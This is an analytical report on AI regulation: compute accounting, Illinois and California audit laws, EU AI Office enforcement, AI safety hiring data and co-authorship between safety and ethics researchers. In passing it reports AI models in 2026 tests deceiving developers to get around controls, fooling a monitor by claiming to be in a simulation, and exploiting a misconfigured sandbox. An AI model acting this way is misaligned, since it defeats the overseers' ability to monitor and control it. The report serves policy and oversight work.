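A company with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time, performs about 1.04 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a company owns can therefore work out the most computing it could have done. But the company also uses those chips to answer customers' questions, so the inspector can't tell from the total how much computing went to training.

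The company could save copies of the model during training and let the inspector rerun a few randomly chosen segments to check whether each saved copy leads to the next. This would be evidence that the reported training took place. It wouldn't reveal a second, unreported training run, so the inspector would also have to account for the rest of the chips' time, without reading customers' data or copying the weights.

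Neither law requires anything like this, and regulators still rely mainly on the company's own figures. That hardly matters for the largest labs, because nobody doubts that they are above the threshold. It would matter for a company close to it, or for an agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

Legislators also need engineers to help write the definition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its limit, along with the original training. Otherwise, a company could stay below the limit by moving more of the work into the later stages.

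### Audits in Illinois and California

That Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large developers of the most advanced AI to hire independent auditors. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026)), and the governor signed it in July 2026. It is the first state law in the United States to require such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Comparable laws in California and New York require safety frameworks and reports but no audits, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

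California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for them, but it does not require these developers to hire one. The governor signed it together with SB 813, which concerns organizations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law (CIO Dive).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Anyone who audits AI controls needed for compliance with state law |
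| Main duty | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Registration before offering or doing such audits, from 2029 |
| Competence | Demonstrated ability, including experience hiring experts in frontier-model safety | The team must together have the necessary knowledge and skills |
| Independence | No financial interest on either side; the fee can't depend on the result | No auditing of one's own work; a 12-month gap for people who worked on the subject at the company |
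| Breach | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Removal from the register and referral to the authorities |

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the statute and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer with an unambitious framework could pass every year, while a more careful one that misses its own targets could face a penalty. The Illinois fines are also small. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be about $600 million in Europe but $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

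The statute's rules on auditor access are among its better parts. The developer must give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, unredacted, though it may require them to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

The statute's definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's break-ins of 2026 would probably not have qualified. OpenAI's break-in is a less clear case, because the statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where this materially increases catastrophic risk. Leveson would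 probably object to the definition, since she thinks organizations should learn from weak controls before those controls contribute to a disaster.

### What an auditor has to know

An Illinois auditor has to examine how a developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of its own internal use of AI. The auditor also has to assess whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. One person is unlikely to understand biology experiments, network security, reinforcement learning and company management, and both states allow for this by setting requirements for a team or firm.

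Accountants already know how to do part of the job, such as tracing whether a company follows its procedures, deciding how many records to sample and resisting a client who wants a better result. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and competence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards, which include professional competence. But an accountant could confirm that a monitor ran every day of the year without noticing that it accepted a model's claim to be in a simulation, as one of Anthropic's monitors did.

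Groups such as METR and AISI have people who would notice, but they have much less experience with routine yearly audits. METR had expected to need eight weeks for Anthropic's four incidents alone. Security companies know how intruders get in, but some also sell services to the labs. Under California's rules, Irregular could not audit the test environments it built for Anthropic.

The number of people needed may be fairly small. If eight developers each required ten specialists for three months, the work would keep 20 people busy all year. But they would have to be independent of the labs, which also want to hire them, and judging by Chaver's count, security specialists would be especially hard to find. Mixed teams seem the most realistic option, with an audit firm in charge of the evidence and borrowed specialists interpreting it. The specialists would need enough authority to block a report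 over poor test results, even if the paperwork looked fine.

Registration won't show which auditors are good. California will publish each auditor's methods and certifications, but it sets no exam, and its website must say that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must follow recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, which makes auditors easier to recruit but less independent, since they could join the lab soon afterwards.

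### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines for breaches of the European rules (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Civil society groups and researchers wanted it to act soon. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI said that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission promised a "constructive dialogue" with companies while President Trump was threatening retaliation over a European fine against Google.

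The first formal requests for information went out within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models and saw the AI Office's supervision firsthand. One set of requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

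In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office sent the two companies questions about the summer's break-ins because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applies. One difficulty is that it regulates companies that put models on the European market, while the break-ins happened in tests, and one of the models was for internal research. The Code does cover the period before release, which helps the Commission with companies that signed it, but the Code explains the Act and can't extend it to cases the Act doesn't cover.

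A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the rules, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) noted while the Commission was reviewing the replies. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or a formal finding against any AI lab under these rules.

The AI Office needs people who can tell a good reply from a bad one. In 2025, the Code's chairs called for 100 staff in its AI safety unit and for faster hiring at higher pay, citing the UK's AISI as a model. They complained that staff had so many urgent deadlines that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". The Office now has the support of 60 independent scientists and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). These advisers can help judge difficult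 cases, but the Office still needs staff who can spend two months on one company's records.

### How detailed the rules should be

Engineers have good reasons to distrust detailed legal text in this field. Researchers can no longer learn much about the newest models from many biology benchmarks that looked useful a year or two ago. If a law had made one of them the official test, companies would have to keep running it and could train their models to do well on it. Better methods might not satisfy the law until someone amended it. The 10^25 threshold was sensible at first but quickly became a poor one, and the Code itself took nine months to write.

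But vague rules leave companies to judge themselves. If a statute penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers will advise it to promise less. The company can also change the framework. Anthropic's new wording for its CB-2 threshold appears to set a higher bar, and under the Illinois statute a developer could make a material change of this kind by publishing the new text with a justification within 30 days. An auditor would then check the company against the new wording.

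The European Code tries to avoid both problems by requiring the "state of the art" and accepting other methods that work equally well or better. The required standard can then rise without an amendment, and the chairs also recommended a review about every two years. But only a handful of companies build these models, so the state of the art is largely whatever they do. Independent researchers can raise it if they get enough access to show that a better method works.

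Open wording is much easier to justify for risk assessment than for security. Nobody knows how to measure reliably whether a model would help a beginner make a virus, so a fixed test would give false confidence. Security engineers have understood access limits, approval by two people and the removal of unused accounts for decades, and an inspector can check them on site. RAND's scale is uncertain mostly at the top, so immature science is a poor reason to have removed Level 3 from the Code.

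## Who is hired and who works with whom

Illinois auditors, European regulators and AI labs will try to recruit from the same small group of specialists. Job advertisements give some idea of whom employers want. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 vacancies in AI safety and security at 540 organizations on its public job board, and tagged each with the few skills that mattered most.

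### What employers advertise for

| Employer | Posts | Information security | Software engineering | Research | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | 645 | 48.7% | 39.2% | 37.1% | 14.0% |
| Universities | 229 | 19.7% | – | 85.6% | 22.3% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | – | 33.0% | 54.4% | 39.1% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | – | 11.7% | 40.4% | 74.9% |
| Non-governmental organizations | 440 | – | – | 46.6% | 29.8% |
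| All posts | 3,654 | 18.7% | 20.7% | 43.0% | 24.4% |

A dash means the skill was not among the most common for that employer and no figure is available. The last row also covers many employers outside the groups, such as small companies.

Labs posted 18% of all vacancies but 46% of those that called for information security. About 12% of the vacancies outside the labs called for it. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it plausible that there would be more than 75 security roles within ten years. The board listed 683 in three years, though many of them probably wouldn't fit their narrower idea of the job.

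The UK's AISI posted more than half of the public-sector vacancies. Three-quarters of the posts at other public institutions called for policy skills, but AISI advertised for researchers more often than for policy staff, and a third of its posts were for software engineers.

Of 349 leadership posts across all employers, 52% were tagged for management and 34% for policy, but only 9% for research and 6% for information security. The tags cover only the main skills, so a director may still need to understand the technical work.

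### What the vacancies can't show

Nearly half of the lab posts on the board called for information security, but this overstates security's share of lab hiring. The board doesn't list jobs that advance AI capabilities at the leading labs, and at one point it limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, so the total leaves out most of the engineers who build the labs' products. In 2025, Anthropic counted 5.2% of its employees as working in security, while 45.5% of its posts on the board had the security tag.

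Some of the lab posts may also be ordinary corporate security. 80,000 Hours normally looks at a role for less than a minute if it knows the employer and the type of job. It says in its career guide *AI security* that many positions in the field resemble conventional cybersecurity and are less neglected. If half of the 314 security posts at labs were of this kind, removing them would lower the share from 49% to 32%. But the distinction is not sharp, because ordinary work such as securing employees' laptops can also stop a thief from using one to reach the model weights.

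The numbers are also counts of advertisements, not of people hired. An employer may advertise one job twice or hire five people through one advertisement, and many jobs are never publicly advertised.

The biggest gap in the data on disciplines is that the board has no tag for psychology, social science, biology or even machine learning. A psychologist who studies flattery, a virologist who designs laboratory trials and a specialist in reinforcement learning would all come under "research". The 43% figure therefore doesn't show whether employers want many social scientists or hardly any. Someone could find out by reading the 1,571 research advertisements and recording the qualifications listed in each.

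Only 44 posts (1.2%) have the law tag, which looks very low for a field with new statutes in Europe and several American states. However, 27 of those 44 posts also have the policy tag, so other legal work may be tagged only as policy. Readers of 80,000 Hours are also not the obvious audience for a law firm's job advertisements.

### Who is hard to find

In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs fellowships for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. A major difficulty they reported was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so organizations look for people who need little supervision. To judge candidates, they rely mainly on their own experience working with them or on a trusted colleague's recommendation.

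Hiring through recommendations probably puts people from other disciplines at a disadvantage. A bank's security engineer or an experimental psychologist may be excellent but know nobody whose recommendation an AI safety group would recognize.

The interviews also showed that researchers at the labs try out safety methods, while other staff build them into products without making the model worse at programming or following instructions. The second job needs senior software engineers, and labs fill it largely from their existing staff, so the job board probably understates how much safety work is software engineering.

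In governance, many technically strong candidates did not know how government works, for example which agencies exist or how officials make policy. The interviewees thought people learned this mostly by working in government. MATS held fewer interviews on governance than on technical work, and it describes its findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS also trains researchers, so it would hear most about the shortage of people to supervise them.

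For *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), Barnes and his colleague Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organizations. The respondents had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Security specialists weren't on the list. Barnes doesn't say how many people named each group. The survey results are consistent with the job board, since nearly half of the security vacancies were at a few labs, and those labs could account for only a few of the 38 respondents.

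The supply of new people is also skewed towards technical research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what organizations have published about hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships that year, but finds very few programmes that train people in AI security. The same person wrote the review and compiled the vacancy figures, and the review relies heavily on MATS, so these sources are less independent than they look and would probably all miss the same employers.

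### Can security experts learn AI faster than AI experts learn security?

80,000 Hours advises experienced security professionals to apply for AI security jobs straight away. It argues that the knowledge of AI these jobs require is mostly conceptual, so people can teach it to themselves. Learning to look at a system the way an attacker does takes much more practice.

The argument is reasonable, but 80,000 Hours gives no data for it. Its example is early research on AI control, which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it's misaligned. Much of that research overlooked useful ideas from sandboxing, which security engineers had developed for similar problems. The example shows that AI researchers didn't know enough about security, but not that they would have been slow to learn it or that security engineers would have quickly learned why models misbehave.

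The survey of 38 leaders offers some outside support. Several told Barnes that people with one to three years of relevant experience could learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship, except for technical AI research. That exception matches the cases of 2026. Someone who doesn't know how reinforcement learning works can close unused accounts, but could hardly have designed the replays that Anthropic used to study Mythos 5.

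The experience of the product engineers who joined Anthropic's spring security drive suggests that engineers can also learn security quickly, but they were learning to carry out a plan rather than devise one. Nobody seems to have run a proper test, which would give a group of security engineers and a group of machine-learning engineers six months to learn each other's field. Both groups would then have to find the flaw in a misconfigured sandbox and explain why a model had exploited it.

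### One person with two skills, or a team

80,000 Hours says people with deep experience in both security and machine learning are rare and among the most sought-after candidates. It also says that most security roles require little or no prior knowledge of AI.

Vacancies show the same pattern. Of the 314 security posts at labs, 129 also called for software engineering and only 52 for research. This suggests that labs want security staff who can program more often than ones who can do research, and that they hire researchers separately. At universities, where people who work on security usually publish about it, 32 of the 45 security posts also called for research. These counts may miss some combinations, because an advertisement can ask for knowledge of machine learning even if the job board doesn't list it as a main skill.

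By contrast, research and policy were the most common pair on the whole board, with 414 posts, and nearly half of all policy posts also called for research. A team can assign a firewall and a training run to different people, but someone who drafts a rule about model testing has to understand how the testing works.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Outsiders have difficulty seeing whether specialists in a company work together. Published papers list their authors, and researchers have used them to study the best-known split in the field, between "AI ethics" and "AI safety". AI ethics researchers study bias, discrimination, privacy and accountability, usually in systems already in use. Much of this is AI safety by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but ethics researchers have their own conferences and often disagree with the people who call their work AI safety.

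*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes two complaints behind the dispute. Ethics researchers say that concern about unlikely catastrophes diverts money, talent and attention from people AI already harms, most of them from marginalized groups. Engineers reply that ethics researchers often call for goals like justice or inclusion without saying what to change in a model or its training.

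Each complaint applies to only some of the work. Ethics research can be specific about what to change, as it was about the healthcare model that used cost as a measure of illness. Studying reward hacking helps explain faults in current products as well as possible catastrophes.

### Who writes papers with whom

To measure the split between safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". Keywords alone let in too many irrelevant papers, with false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics on a hand-labelled test set. They therefore used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 matching papers and kept those that were mainly about one of the two fields, which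 left 6,442.

Each paper's label came from the keywords:

safety score = safety matches / (safety matches + ethics matches)

A paper with a score of 1 counts as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. The keywords are a crude guide. "Testing" and "validation" are both on the safety list, so a paper on fair hiring that mentions validation would count as mixed. Each author also has a score, calculated in the same way from all their papers together.

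Roytburg and Miller then linked everyone who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. Their main result concerns homophily, the tendency to work with similar people:

homophily = links within a community / all links

They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors who both work exclusively on safety or both work exclusively on ethics. The share was lower for each field separately, at 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, because each collaboration between the fields counts in both fields' totals. These percentages imply about 277 collaborations within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the two, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the overall share would have been about 51%.

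But the word "exclusively" can't be right, because a paper written jointly by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. The links between the communities must therefore involve authors with mixed records whom the calculation placed on one side. Such authors make up 2,328 of the 4,564 people in the network, or 51%.

More accurately, the 83.1% figure means that most co-authors lean the same way. Some of this agreement is built in, because co-authors share at least one paper, which counts toward both of their scores. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, which shows that the pattern isn't chance but doesn't remove the effect of shared papers. They also didn't compare the split between safety and ethics with the split between other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing,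 so it is unclear whether it is unusually deep.

Their claim that a few people hold the two communities together is weaker, because well-connected people are important in almost any network of authors. The 5% of authors with the most links lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure is still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled.

The distances between researchers also show a less clear divide between safety and ethics than the homophily figure suggests. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs are this close, against 23.6% of safety–safety pairs. Ethics researchers are thus slightly less often connected to each other than to safety researchers, which suggests that ethics research is itself scattered.

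### What co-authorship leaves out

Co-authorship links don't show whether a safety researcher has read an ethics paper, used its data or got advice from its author. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation, not a lack of intellectual exchange. They also left out preprints and company reports, where a lot of safety research appears.

More importantly for hiring, the study doesn't record anyone's discipline. It can put two computer scientists from the same department on opposite sides of the divide, and a psychologist and an engineer who write a safety paper together on the same side. It also can't show whether safety researchers work with security engineers, because the instructions to the language model excluded papers about traditional cybersecurity threats. A network of who worked together on Anthropic's internal security drive would show this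 better, but no company publishes one.

The label "safety" is doubtful too. In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Oduro classified papers from many of the same conferences using a narrower definition that focuses on highly capable systems. They agreed with 81% of the ethics labels they could compare, but with only 27% of the safety labels. They put most of the remaining safety-labelled papers under reliability or general machine learning. Many of the "safety researchers" in the co-authorship network may therefore work on making image classifiers more robust and have no part in the dispute with AI ethics.

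### More safety papers, few studies of people

Silva and Oduro's own count covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences. By their definition, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share of papers on ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, and was 6.0% in 2025.

At these conferences, ethics research kept roughly the same share of papers while safety research multiplied, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. By this measure, safety did not displace ethics. But the share of papers is weak evidence about funding or political attention, which is mostly what ethics researchers mean when they complain that safety takes resources from their field.

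The kind of evidence in the safety papers is more worrying. About 94% used automated metrics, and less than 1% used evidence from systems in actual use. Only 1.1% studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, even though Bo and colleagues found that safety researchers say they want more such studies.

This is partly because Silva and Oduro looked at machine-learning conferences, which attract work that machine-learning reviewers know how to judge. Control, deception, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, although labs put a lot of work into these subjects. Much of that work appears in system cards and preprints, as Active Site's trial with novices did. The count is good evidence of what peer-reviewed conferences publish, but it understates how much the whole field studies people. Silva and Oduro also had language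 models classify titles and abstracts, so the count would miss a study of people that an abstract doesn't mention.

### The case that safety is too technical

The critics made their case before most of this growth. In 2023 the British government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. In a *Science* editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued that governments and companies were turning to a young technical field that could not answer the critical questions. They said companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, wanted a sociotechnical approach instead.

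Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh made a similar argument about the taskforce's call for "more technical experts" in *A shrinking path to safety* (Edinburgh Futures Institute, 2023). They recalled that engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, which left women at greater risk. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, were less accurate for patients with darker skin and missed dangerously low levels during the COVID pandemic.

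These examples show that technical experts can competently solve the wrong problem. Technical work still matters, because someone has to design a better dummy or sensor once the error is known. Vallor and Luger accept this and agree that the government needed much more technical expertise, but they object to relying on it alone. They also raise two questions that engineering can't answer: whose values an AI system should follow, and who decides which harms count as significant.

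Both texts are less clear about whom an employer should hire. A call for social expertise could mean a psychologist to design an experiment, a sociologist to observe a workplace, or a philosopher to examine a definition. When GPT-4o flattered users, for example, OpenAI needed a psychologist. The three can't replace one another any more than a cryptographer can replace a specialist in reinforcement learning.

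The taskforce later became AISI. More than half of AISI's vacancies called for research, but they weren't tagged for social science, so they don't show whether it took the advice. Its work is a better clue, because the persuasion experiments it ran with Oxford researchers were social science.

Some researchers have tried to bring the two sides together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day meeting in November 2023 between safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability. Lazar was one of the organizers. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) propose research that treats AI systems as parts of larger social systems. Their group includes the well-known technical safety researchers Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, as well as Julian Michael, who led one of the debate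 experiments. Clearly, some people in both communities want to work together, though a workshop and an agenda are much easier to produce than a joint experiment.

### The case for separate communities

Separation also has advantages. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, favour more cooperation on shared problems but take the case for separation seriously. Two communities with different assumptions can pursue independent lines of research, and forcing them to agree on a common approach could weaken both. Researchers who stay out of the dispute can concentrate on concrete work, and groups that divide the labour can support the same regulation without first settling which risks matter most.

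Specialized communities are also better at judging their own work. Cryptographers are more likely than a mixed panel to find the flaw in a protocol, and experimental psychologists are more likely to notice a misleading control group. If a field rewards every paper for combining disciplines, it may get more of what Bo and colleagues call human-washing, where researchers add a few participants for show. Someone who spends half her time learning a second field also has less time to become excellent at the first.

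Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh tried to measure how often the two communities engage with each other. They collected 3,555 papers and had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score how far each one discussed the other side's positions and combined both sides' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 papers both engaged in real discussion and tried to connect the two fields, while 32 tried to discredit the other side.

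The 95.4% doesn't establish disengagement as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it, a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, because a low score can have other causes. A paper about the internal workings of a small model may have no reason to mention AI ethics, and most papers in any specialty ignore most neighbouring specialties.

Division of labour causes trouble when neither group works on a problem, or when one group keeps rediscovering what the other already knows. Developers train models and build filters to suppress toxic language, and they regard this as safety work. Silva and Oduro found several papers showing that such measures harm some of the people they should protect, especially speakers of African American English. Like almost all research on racial harm, these papers present it as a matter of ethics, so the engineers who maintain the filters might never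 see them.

Solving that problem doesn't require the two communities to merge. A lab could give one person the job of following the ethics conferences and turning relevant findings into tests for the filter team. That person would need to understand both kinds of research, but their colleagues could remain specialists.
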